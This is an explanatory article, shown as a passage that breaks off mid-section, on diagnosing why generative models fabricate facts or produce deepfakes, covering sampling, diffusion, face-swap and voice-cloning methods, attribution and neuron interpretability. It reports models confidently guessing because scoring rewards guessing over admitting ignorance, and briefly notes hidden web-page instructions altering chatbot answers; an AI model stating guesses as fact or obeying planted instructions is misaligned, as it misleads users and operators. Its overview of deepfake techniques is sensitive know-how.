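# Post-hoc diagnosis of fabricated and manipulated outputs from generative models

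## What fabricated and manipulated outputs are and how models produce them

Post-hoc diagnosis means finding out what caused a generative model to produce a false statement or a fake image after it has done so. A generative model learns from a large collection of examples and produces new text, images, video or sound of the same kind. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models of text, while image generators and voice-cloning services run on models of pictures and speech. All of them sometimes produce false outputs, such as a citation to a nonexistent court case, a wrong deadline for registering to vote, or a photograph of two people together who never met.

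Nothing in a fabricated or manipulated output shows what caused it, and a false date looks just like a true one. People have looked for the cause in how developers train and score models, the network's internal mechanisms, the training data, the prompt and the documents supplied with it, and, for faked pictures and recordings, the aims and tools of the person who made them.

Once a picture is known to be synthetic or a sentence false, diagnosis is the work of finding out why the model produced that particular falsehood instead of the truth or a different falsehood.

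### Hallucinations and deepfakes

A hallucination is an output that has the form of a fact, or of a faithful report of some source, but is false or has no support. In an image, it is content that the real data could not contain, such as a hand with six fingers. Definitions differ in their details. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), a survey of research on large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots), includes logical contradictions as well as factual errors and fabrications. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (Šekrst, 2026) starts from false outputs presented as reliable, then adopts an earlier division into two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. For example, a summary gives 2021 as the year regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine, when the article it summarises gives 2019. An extrinsic hallucination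 adds something that nobody can verify from the source, though it may be true.

Whether an output is false is a separate question from whether its sources support it, and an investigator has to settle early which is at issue. States United's *AI and Elections* describes an early 2026 study, commissioned by The New York Times, of the AI Overviews that Google places above its search results. Between 37% and 56% of the answers, depending on the model, made assertions that the cited pages did not support. That is a very high rate of unsupported answers, but it does not measure how many were false.

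In computer vision, from around 2000, "face hallucination" meant sharpening a blurred face by deliberately adding plausible detail. "Hallucination" later came to mean an error, first in machine translation and image recognition and then, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, in chatbots. The term remains in use, although many researchers dislike it because it suggests a mind with faulty perceptions. Šekrst notes that these outputs do not, so far, correspond to any mental state and arise from probabilistic mechanisms.

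Hallucinations in court filings are the best documented, because judges record them in their decisions. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in cases where generative AI produced fake citations or other invented material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases in late November 2026. The quarterly count fell that year from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and does not regard the problem as a major one. The count alone cannot confirm that explanation, because it includes only fabrications that a judge noticed, and it would also fall if lawyers checked their citations more carefully.

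A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI to show a person or event falsely. The word joins "deep learning" and "fake", and comes from the username of a Reddit member who began posting face-swapped pornographic videos of celebrities in late 2017. Sexual images are still a large part of the problem. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports a survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, led by RMIT University in Melbourne. Seven per cent reported that, when they were adults, someone had used AI to make or alter intimate images of them, had shared such images, or had threatened to share them.

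Men in that survey reported the abuse more than twice as often as women, 10.2% against 3.8%. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) found the reverse in an audit of 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union. The audit linked 138 women and nine men to deepfake pornography, about one woman in fourteen and one man in five hundred. The two studies measured different things. The survey asked ordinary adults about their own experiences, including threats, while Shultz searched for pornographic material connected with members of parliament.

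The other large group is political. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos before the American midterm elections of November 2026 did not disclose that they contained AI material. Many AI-made ads deceive nobody, and an ad is a deepfake in the sense used here only if it shows a person or event falsely.

The most important question for diagnosis is whether anybody asked for the false content. Nobody asks for a hallucination. A lawyer who receives an invented precedent wanted a real one, so the explanation has to come from the model, its data or its input. A deepfake, by contrast, is usually what its maker requested. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes The New York Times on campaigns that used AI to make opponents appear alongside polarising Democrats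 such as Hillary Clinton. Clinton appears in the picture because a campaign wanted her there, so diagnosis still has to establish who made the file and with which tool.

A deepfake can also contain a hallucination. For example, someone may ask a model for a fake image of a candidate at a rally and get a candidate with three hands. In text, the user can supply part of the falsehood. Someone once asked ChatGPT about "Harold Coward's idea of dynamic canonicity", a made-up idea credited to a real scholar, and ChatGPT answered with the title and argument of a book that Coward never wrote. A diagnosis that treated this answer as one error would miss that the user supplied the false idea and the model added the false book.

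### How a language model produces a false sentence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software around the model then picks one token according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, and appends it to the text. Then the whole computation runs again on the longer text. A paragraph is the result of a few hundred such rounds, and its overall probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it:

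p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The model learns its probabilities mainly in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The training procedure goes through an enormous amount of text, compares the model's prediction at each position with the token that follows, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. If the text often repeats "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", a good model will put nearly all of the probability on "Warsaw" after the words "Marie Curie was born in".

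The next example involves a person about whom the training text contains almost nothing. Hendrika Valkenaar is an invented Dutch botanist from the town of Deventer, and the prompt is "The Dutch botanist Hendrika Valkenaar was born in". The figures below are also invented, and each place name counts as one token.

| Next token | Probability as computed | After lowering the temperature to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
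| Amsterdam | 22% | 47% |
| Rotterdam | 13% | 16% |
| Utrecht | 12% | 14% |
| The Hague | 10% | 10% |
| Leiden | 8% | 6% |
| Groningen | 6% | 4% |
| Deventer (true) | 2% | 0.4% |
| 27 other Dutch towns, 1% each | 27% | 3% |

The probabilities in the middle column are sensible, since Dutch people tend to come from Dutch towns, and more often from the large ones. They might describe Dutch botanists in general almost perfectly. But the sentence needs one town, so the model samples one. In 98 runs out of 100, the resulting sentence is fluent, plausible and false. Exactly the same computation produces a true sentence in the other two, so a fluent false answer is an ordinary result of this procedure and doesn't come from a separate faulty process.

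The right-hand column shows what happens when an operator lowers the temperature to try to make the output more cautious. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before sampling. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature T, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the total is again 100%. At T = 0.5, each probability is squared before rescaling. Amsterdam rises from 22% to 47% and Deventer drops below 0.5%, so the answers become more consistent but even less likely to be right.

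A second common setting, top-p sampling, has a similar effect here. It keeps only the most probable tokens, as many as it takes to reach a chosen total probability, and discards the rest as likely nonsense. If the total is 70%, the six largest cities are enough to reach it, so Deventer cannot be picked.

Šekrst describes both settings as a trade-off between creativity and factual accuracy, in which higher temperatures allow less probable tokens. This holds when the truth is the most probable continuation, but for Valkenaar it is not. Šekrst also says that a hallucination does not depend solely on an improbable token. Lamba and colleagues list token selection among the causes that arise while a model is running, alongside ambiguous context and sensitivity to the wording of the prompt. In the Valkenaar example, though, no town had a high probability even before sampling began, so sampling only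 decides which wrong town appears.

One error also leads to others. Once the model has written "Amsterdam", the word becomes part of the input for the next step, and the model computes what usually follows in a biography of somebody from Amsterdam. It might add a school there, then a post at the city's botanical garden. Each detail fits the ones before it, so the finished paragraph is more coherent than a set of independent guesses would be, and readers who take coherence as a sign of truth will find it persuasive.

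After pretraining alone, a model rarely produces "I don't know", because biographies do not contain that phrase. Developers train chatbots further to make them likely to decline some questions, which researchers call abstention. However, researchers have argued on statistical grounds that the usual training and scoring still favour guessing.

Current chatbots also often search the web before they answer. The software adds the pages it finds to the prompt, where they shift the probabilities like any other text. A page with Valkenaar's birthplace could raise the probability of Deventer from 2% to almost certain, but a page with the wrong town would raise that town's probability just as readily. Access to good records therefore helps a lot in legal work. Free Law Project, an American nonprofit, lets AI assistants look up real cases in its archive instead of guessing (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check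 AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most current image generators, and many video generators, are diffusion models. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many small steps. Researchers introduced the idea in 2015, borrowing from the physics of how particles spread out. It reached a wide public in 2022 with systems such as Stable Diffusion.

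Training starts by spoiling good images. The procedure takes a picture from the training set and mixes it with random noise, like the static on an old television. Sometimes it adds a little, sometimes so much that nothing of the picture is visible. For each pixel the mixture is

noisy value = a × clean value + b × noise, with a² + b² = 1

and a shrinks as b grows. Suppose a pixel has the clean value 0.8, the noise at that spot happens to be −0.5, and the mix is a = 0.8, b = 0.6. The noisy value is then 0.64 − 0.30 = 0.34. The network receives the noisy picture and the noise level, and has to output the noise, here −0.5. Since the procedure added the noise itself, it knows the correct answer and can correct the network after every attempt. If the network gets −0.5 right, simple arithmetic recovers the clean value: (0.34 + 0.30) / 0.8 = 0.8.

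The network can't estimate the noise in a pixel from that pixel alone, so it also uses the pixels around it. If they look like the edge of a cheek, the pixel was probably skin-coloured before the noise was added. To estimate noise, the network therefore has to learn what pictures look like, including which colours sit next to each other, how shadows fall, and that an arm usually ends in a hand.

Generation runs the process backwards, starting from pure noise. The network estimates the noise in the picture, the software removes part of that estimate, and the slightly cleaner picture goes back in. This repeats perhaps a few dozen times. The early rounds settle the broad layout, such as where the sky ends and how many figures there are, and the later ones fill in texture. The starting noise is random and has no original picture hidden in it, so a different random start gives a different image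 for the same request. Many systems, including Stable Diffusion, work on a compressed version of the picture because this takes less computation, then expand the result to full size at the end.

A text prompt steers the process. The training images come with captions, and a separate network turns each caption into a list of numbers that the main network receives along with the noisy picture. The main network therefore learns to estimate the noise in a picture that is supposed to show, for example, a horse. During generation, the software commonly makes two estimates in each round, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them. This moves the picture further towards whatever distinguishes images with that caption from images in general. A stronger setting makes pictures match the prompt more closely, but they become somewhat less varied and natural.

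This procedure doesn't include counting fingers or checking a map. OpenAI's video model Sora produced a clip of a steam train on the Glenfinnan Viaduct in Scotland that looks convincing at first glance. But the clip shows two tracks where the real viaduct has one, and the train runs on the wrong side and has a second chimney. One carriage also bends along its length as it rounds the curve, which no real carriage could do. A second track is physically possible, so a viewer would need a photograph of the real viaduct to spot that error. Double-track railways in the training footage may well explain it, but without a test this is a guess.

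### How people make deepfakes

People were altering photographs in the nineteenth century, and in 1997 a system called Video Rewrite changed footage of a speaker so that the mouth matched different words. Machine learning reduced the labour involved. The methods work in different ways, which affects the traces and faults they leave.

The classic face swap uses an autoencoder, a network made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the face from that list. To put person B's face on person A's body, the maker trains one shared encoder on pictures of both people, with a separate decoder to rebuild each person's face. Because the encoder has to serve both decoders, its numbers come to describe what the two sets of pictures have in common: the angle of the head, the expression, and the light. Each decoder learns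 what is peculiar to its person's face. To make the swap, a frame of A goes through the shared encoder and then through B's decoder, which produces B's face with A's expression. Software blends that face into the original frame and repeats the process for every frame.

The usual faults result from the system's design. A hand or a strand of hair across the face disrupts the reconstruction. If the system processes each frame separately, the face can flicker. Some of A's features may also appear in B's face.

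Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, made fakes far more realistic from the mid-2010s. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Each time the discriminator succeeds, training adjusts the generator, so flaws that give the fakes away tend to disappear. Makers of fakes added this adversarial training to face-swap decoders, and also used GANs to produce faces of people who do not exist. Diffusion models have since taken over most image generation, but many older fakes, and much of the research on detecting them, date from the GAN period.

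With a diffusion model, a user can alter one part of a photograph and leave the rest unchanged. The software adds noise only to the chosen region, then removes it under a new prompt, using the untouched surroundings as a guide. The new part takes on the lighting and perspective of those surroundings, which makes such edits hard to see. To produce a particular person in an entirely new scene, the model needs information about that person's face. A user can supply it through a little extra training, as with DreamBooth, a method that researchers at Google and Boston University published in 2022, which needs three to five pictures of the subject. A user can also give the model a numerical description of the face along with the text prompt, which requires no new training.

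Early high-quality fakes often needed hours of footage of the target. Shultz writes that a single official portrait is now enough to fake a politician, so anyone who holds office can be a target.

In voice cloning, one network converts a short speech sample, only a few seconds long in some systems since about 2020, into numbers that describe the voice's pitch, timbre and accent. A second network, trained on many speakers to turn text into speech, uses those numbers to produce audio of that voice reading a script. Some newer systems instead treat sound as a sequence of tokens and continue it from the sample, much as a language model continues a prompt. For a talking video, another model fits the lip movements to the new audio.

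In all of these methods, a person decides who is shown and what they do, by choosing B's face and the footage of A, typing a description of the scene, or writing the script. The model generates the output from those choices and introduces any faults in the execution. Tracing a deepfake to its maker and tool requires forensic methods and is quite different from finding out why a model invented a birthplace.

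### The three steps of a diagnosis

A full diagnosis has three steps: locating the false part of the output, proposing a cause, and testing that cause with an intervention. An intervention means changing one suspected cause while holding everything else fixed, to see whether the output changes. A diagnosis can cover a single output, such as one invented legal precedent, or a type of output, such as the invented precedents of one chatbot.

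A wrong answer is rarely entirely wrong, so locating the false part takes more care than it seems to. Hicks distinguishes several mistakes in AI-written legal work by how each is caught. The table below covers three of them and, for each, adds a cause that an investigator might check first.

| Mistake | What catches it | A cause to test first |
|---|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | A search in a database of court records | The prompt contained no real record, and sampling filled in a typical case name |
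| The case exists but does not support the point | A careful reading of the case | The software retrieved only a fragment, or the model attached a real name to an invented ruling |
| The case exists, but a later court overturned it | A citator, a service that tracks whether decisions still stand | The training text or the retrieved page is older than the reversal |

Free Law Project's lookup tool checks whether a cited case exists by searching more than 18 million citations, but Hicks says it cannot detect whether the case has been misread. A team that relies on the tool will therefore find many invented cases and few misread ones, and may misjudge how common each error is.

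Proposing a cause is the easiest of the three steps, and the one where people most often stop. In the autumn of 2026 a senior British prosecutor cited a non-existent case to the High Court in London. Two judges called the explanation for it "unsatisfactory". *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the Guardian's understanding that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search. This explains how the citation got into court, but not why the search system produced it. The model may have made up a plausible case name with no page behind it, the search may have returned a page that already contained the fake case, or the query may have been worded as if such a precedent existed.

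Each of these predicts a different result, so an intervention can tell them apart. An investigator can run the same query with the suspect page removed, then with the page in place and neutral wording. One run of each proves little because sampling varies. In the Valkenaar example, a second attempt would often give a different town with nothing changed. The investigator therefore has to compare error rates over many runs. If the false citation appears in 40 of 100 runs with a certain page in the prompt and in 3 of 100 without it, the page is a cause of most of the errors, but the three errors without it show that something else can also produce them. Lamba and colleagues, who sort causes into data, training and running conditions, make the related point that these stages interact. Weak training data, for example, can combine with unstable sampling to produce an error.

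Before the American midterms, a study commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' common search queries to seven AI services, and it had collected 151,872 answers by late October. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude's voting answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four, and ChatGPT's one in ten. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on an earlier study that found problems in nearly a third of voting answers. That study counted incomplete answers as well as outdated ones, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

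Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes false answers from chatbots, including one in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. It also reports that the choice of chatbot affected accuracy more than the choice of question. This suggests that the errors have more to do with the individual systems than with the difficulty of the subject, but it doesn't show whether the fault lies in a model, its search tool or the pages it retrieves. A model may even give an outdated deadline because it accurately copied an old web page.

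McQue (2026) covered the study for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, disputed parts of the findings, according to Bot Mutiny. An error rate doesn't establish what caused any single answer. For the Michigan deadlines, an investigator could ask Claude the same question many times with web search on, and as many times with it off. If the wrong dates became rare with search off, the retrieved pages would be the likely source. If they came up just as often, the model could produce them without a bad page, and the investigator could next ask the same question with the state's current election page in the prompt.

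## Why generated outputs come without an explanation

When an ordinary election website shows a wrong date, a programmer can trace it through the code to a database entry. There is no such entry behind the Michigan deadlines that Claude got wrong. Errors like these are hard to trace mostly because of how models learn and run, though companies also withhold information that would help.

### What is missing

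Training builds a generative model by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model performs well. Nobody writes the rules the model follows. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, researchers know exactly what arithmetic a trained network performs, but don't know why that arithmetic produces the network's behaviour.

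Training doesn't produce a record of reasons. In pretraining, the penalty at each position is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Two models might both put 95% on "Warsaw" as Marie Curie's birthplace, one because its training text repeated the fact hundreds of times and the other because it associates Polish scientists in general with Warsaw. Both get the same penalty, about 0.05, so training at this position doesn't favour either basis for the answer. A chatbot will give reasons if a user asks for them, but it generates them with the same next-token procedure. Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues (2024) say in *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* that it is unclear whether such explanations match what happens inside the model.

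A model's weights don't record which documents shaped them. Each batch of training text changes many weights slightly, and later batches change the same weights again, so only the total change remains. Researchers can estimate afterwards which training examples influenced an output, but Oesterling and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computation when the training data runs to trillions of tokens.

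The computation behind one answer is also very long. A typical language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. With 30 billion weights, that makes 60 billion operations per token and 18 trillion for a paragraph of 300 tokens. Anyone who has the weights can in principle save all the intermediate results, but it is hard to turn that record into an account that is short enough to read and still correct.

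Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative AI Models*, a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, that random sampling also makes outputs harder to reproduce and trace. An operator who saves the random numbers can replay a run exactly. But suppose the replay shows that the model gave Amsterdam a probability of 22% and Rotterdam 13%, and that the random draw selected Amsterdam. The operator would still need to explain those probabilities, but given them, only the draw explains why the output was Amsterdam rather than Rotterdam.

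Users of closed models have much less to work with than the companies that run them. They see their own prompt and the answer, but usually not the weights, the training data or the full system prompt, the instructions an operator places before the user's text. Alt and colleagues warn that users depend on the developer or operator and often get too little information to judge the risks. For example, an instruction hidden in a web page can change a chatbot's answer without the user being able to tell. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, allow much closer study, although many come without their training data.

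### Why methods made for classifiers transfer poorly

Researchers had developed ways of explaining opaque models before chatbots became common, mainly for classifiers. A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and ordinary email, and gives a score for each. Two of the best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each part of the input contributed to that score. They need no access to the model's internals. (Another approach is to design models that explain themselves.)

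LIME makes many altered copies of one input, such as an email with different words deleted from each copy, and records the classifier's score for each. It then fits a weighted sum to those scores. A word with a large positive weight pushed the email's score towards "spam".

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the parts of the input. If there are n parts, the contribution of part i is

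φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other parts, |S| is the number of parts in S, and v(S) is the score when only those parts are present. In words, the method adds part i to every possible combination of the others and averages the changes.

Suppose a spam filter gives an email a score of 10% without the words "free" and "prize", 30% with "free" alone, 40% with "prize" alone, and 90% with both. Adding "free" raises the score by 20 points if "prize" is absent and by 50 if it is present, so its contribution is the average, 35 points. The same calculation gives 45 points for "prize". Together the two contributions add up to the 80-point rise from 10% to 90%.

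This method needs a number to explain, so an investigator must first convert the chatbot's answer into one. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call these conversion functions scalarizers. They tested several on summaries and on answers based on supplied documents, and found that their approach could give explanations closer to the model's behaviour around a particular input. The method can therefore be applied to text, but what it explains depends on the number chosen. One common choice is the similarity between the original answer and the answer the model gives after part of the prompt is removed. If "Amsterdam" changes to "Rotterdam" in a long biography of Hendrika Valkenaar, the two texts remain very similar. The method would then mostly explain why the model wrote a botanist's biography, and would explain little about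 the false birthplace. The probability of "Amsterdam" would be a better number here, but an investigator can calculate it directly only if the service reveals token probabilities.

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that with random sampling, the contributions also may not add up to the total. The score for "free" alone is added when calculating the contribution of "free" and subtracted when calculating that of "prize", so it normally cancels out in the sum. If the model generates a new random answer each time, the score could be 30% in one calculation and 36% in the other, and the two would no longer cancel. Saving each result and reusing it restores the sum, but the explanation then depends on whichever answers the model happened to give. Averaging many answers is more reliable but requires more model runs.

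Even a prompt of 20 sentences has 2²⁰ combinations, slightly more than a million, and each needs at least one run of the model. Removing one part at a time takes fewer runs, but it can mislead when parts act together. If two retrieved pages give the same wrong deadline, deleting either one may change nothing, so both look harmless. Naudot and colleagues show that when an effect needs both parts, this method credits each part with the whole effect. They also tried varying only a few neighbouring parts at a time, which reduces the number of runs but can give different scores to two parts that contribute equally.

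Even with a suitable number and unlimited computing time, a text would be hard to explain because it is a long series of choices, each dependent on earlier ones. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) considers methods that explain one token at a time. Suppose the model writes that Valkenaar was born in Amsterdam and then that she worked at the city's botanical garden. Such a method would probably attribute the garden to "Amsterdam", which the model itself generated, so the investigator would have to explain that word too. A different random draw could have produced "Rotterdam", and the rest of the explanation would have changed with it. Amara and colleagues suggest explaining the probabilities of all the leading candidates, which would suit this case because there was no good basis for favouring any of the towns.

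Image outputs are harder to explain. A colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains more than three million values, and a diffusion model revises them together over dozens of rounds. To explain a sixth finger, an investigator could use a separate program to score how abnormal a hand looks, then find which words in the prompt raise the score. Any mistakes in that program would carry over into the explanation. Oesterling and colleagues doubt that many methods made for predictive models transfer directly to large text or image outputs.

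### The dispute over readable neurons

LIME and SHAP vary the input and measure how the output changes. With access to the weights, researchers can also study what happens in between. How much they learn depends partly on whether the network's parts have recognisable meanings. The smallest such part is usually the neuron, a unit that combines many incoming numbers into one, called its activation. A neuron with a strong activation is said to have "fired".

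Researchers generally consider single neurons poor units of explanation because many respond to mixtures of unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). The leading explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads the concepts over overlapping combinations of neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the activations into features that each stand for one concept. Much work on tracing a model's internal steps, including many attribution graphs, relies on these learned features.

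In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view rests on misread evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, and had co-written some of the early research on mixed neurons. He now attributes most of the apparent mixing in Inception v1 to flaws in its design and to weak tools. In a version with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data, he found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, whereas he had earlier found almost none.

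Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, since the two can mean different things. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand about 2–4%. Many mixtures that look arbitrary reflect how the neuron developed. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary. The 90% estimate also depends on how many weak activations the auditor includes and on what counts as one job. One neuron fires strongly for the *Titanic* and weakly for voyages and steam engines, which an auditor could count as one job or several.

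Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-authored. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the part under study, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given the description, a second model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text seldom resembles what a specialised neuron detects. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

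The 92.2% figure comes from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) ran a related test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These results do not change the 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai has not yet tested. But they matter a great deal for diagnosis, because nobody can read an explanation with 286,000 parts, even if each part is clear.

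A narrower question may need far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on one grammar task. The two results are compatible because keeping nearly all of a model's predictions intact is a much stricter requirement than controlling one kind of choice. The number of neurons useful for explaining an invented birthplace probably lies between the two and may vary from case to case.

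In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reported work from Anthropic's fellowship programme that also favours neurons. Shone and Dunlap examined what a neuron adds to the model's output when it fires, whereas earlier studies had mostly examined what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

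The older observation about inputs still holds, but this finding gives it a less troubling interpretation. The finding has limits for diagnosis, because knowing that a neuron promotes "John" doesn't explain why the model favored that name. An investigator still has to trace what activated the neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text, and these usually did less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent related concepts.

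Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting little superposition in the neurons but something like it in the residual stream, the shared list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. If so, a researcher might understand two neurons well and still struggle to follow what passes between them.

It is also unclear how far these findings extend to the best-known chatbots. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether Goodfire's methods work on their unpublished designs, and asks which prompts the findings cover. The choice of prompts matters particularly for hallucinations, because removing weak activations, as Tigges and colleagues did, could leave an average over ordinary text almost unchanged even if those activations contributed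 to a rare false answer. On present evidence, neurons in open models are considerably more readable than most researchers thought in 2023. This gives diagnosis a better starting point, but a list of readable neurons does not explain an output.

### What an explanation must do

An explanation must accurately describe the computation that produced the output, a property researchers call faithfulness. It must also be specific to that output and let us predict what a change would do. People judge these properties poorly by intuition. Oesterling and colleagues cite research in which explanations, even wrong or misleading ones, raised users' trust in a system almost tenfold.

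The fact that language models predict likely text accounts for Valkenaar's false birthplace, but it accounts equally for every other sentence the model writes, including the correct ones. A more specific explanation is that the model had no information about her and gave a typical birthplace for a Dutch botanist. If so, another invented Dutch name should leave the probability of Amsterdam at about 22%, and changing "Dutch" to "Belgian" should produce Brussels or Antwerp. Alternatively, the model may have given the birthplace of a real botanist from Amsterdam with a similar name. In that case, a quite different Dutch surname should make Amsterdam much less likely.

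If the first explanation's predictions hold, it has passed a serious test, but it could still be wrong about what happens inside the model. Another explanation, that the model uses a stored list of Dutch towns in order of size, predicts much the same results when the name changes, even if the network contains nothing like a list. To tell the two explanations apart, an investigator would have to change the activations themselves and see whether the probabilities change as each explanation predicts.

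Methods for reading activations need checks of their own. In 2009 neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions. They had run many statistical comparisons without correcting for the number, and some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same danger in research on AI models, where several widely used methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. A network with random weights has learned nothing about Dutch botanists, so if a method finds an equally convincing "Amsterdam neuron" in it, the one found in the trained model is not evidence of what that model has learned.

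## The view that fabrication follows from how models are trained and scored

The model may have been working normally when it placed Hendrika Valkenaar in Amsterdam. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues develop this idea through theorems and an experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026). They argue that pretraining would produce false statements even if every sentence in the training data were true. Later training removes many of them, but the usual tests of finished models give a higher score for guessing than for admitting ignorance, so developers have a reason to leave the guessing in.

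Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. In November 2025 they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three gave a wrong answer instead of "I don't know".

### From generating to judging

Kalai and colleagues compare generating a valid output with judging whether a given output is valid, which is a yes-or-no problem known as binary classification. They prove that any calibrated model that generates few errors can also serve as a good judge, so where judging is hard, a calibrated model must generate errors.

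To turn a language model into a judge, they look at the probability it gives to an output. Let V be the set of valid outputs and E the set of plausible but false ones, with |V| and |E| for their sizes. The judge accepts an output as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Half of the items in the judge's test are valid outputs from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random from E. Theorem 1 is then

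err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of test items that the judge gets wrong ("iiv" is short for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the outputs its judge accepts and the total probability of those same outputs in the training distribution.

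A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. The condition on δ is weaker, since it compares totals at only one threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave the accepted outputs too much total probability, scaling their probabilities down by a common factor would lower the training penalty, so training would keep adjusting the weights in that direction.

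The factor of 2 is easiest to see for false outputs that the judge accepts. The model generates each one with a probability above 1/|E|, but each makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, because half the test is divided equally among all the errors. The argument for true outputs that the judge rejects relies on calibration. A calibrated model must give the rejected outputs about as much total probability as the training text does. The true ones can take at most 1/|E| each, so most of that probability goes to false outputs.

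Suppose a model has no information about Valkenaar's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 false dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and each date's probability, 1/365, falls just below it. The judge therefore rejects every date, which is right for the false dates and wrong for the true one, so errᵢᵢᵥ is one half. Since the judge accepts nothing, δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

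A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never makes an error, which is consistent with the theorem. Such a model puts all its probability on a response that the training text seldom contains, so δ is close to 1 and the bound falls below zero. The theorem therefore implies that, on unlearnable facts, a pretrained model must either make errors or be badly calibrated.

### Birthdays that appear once

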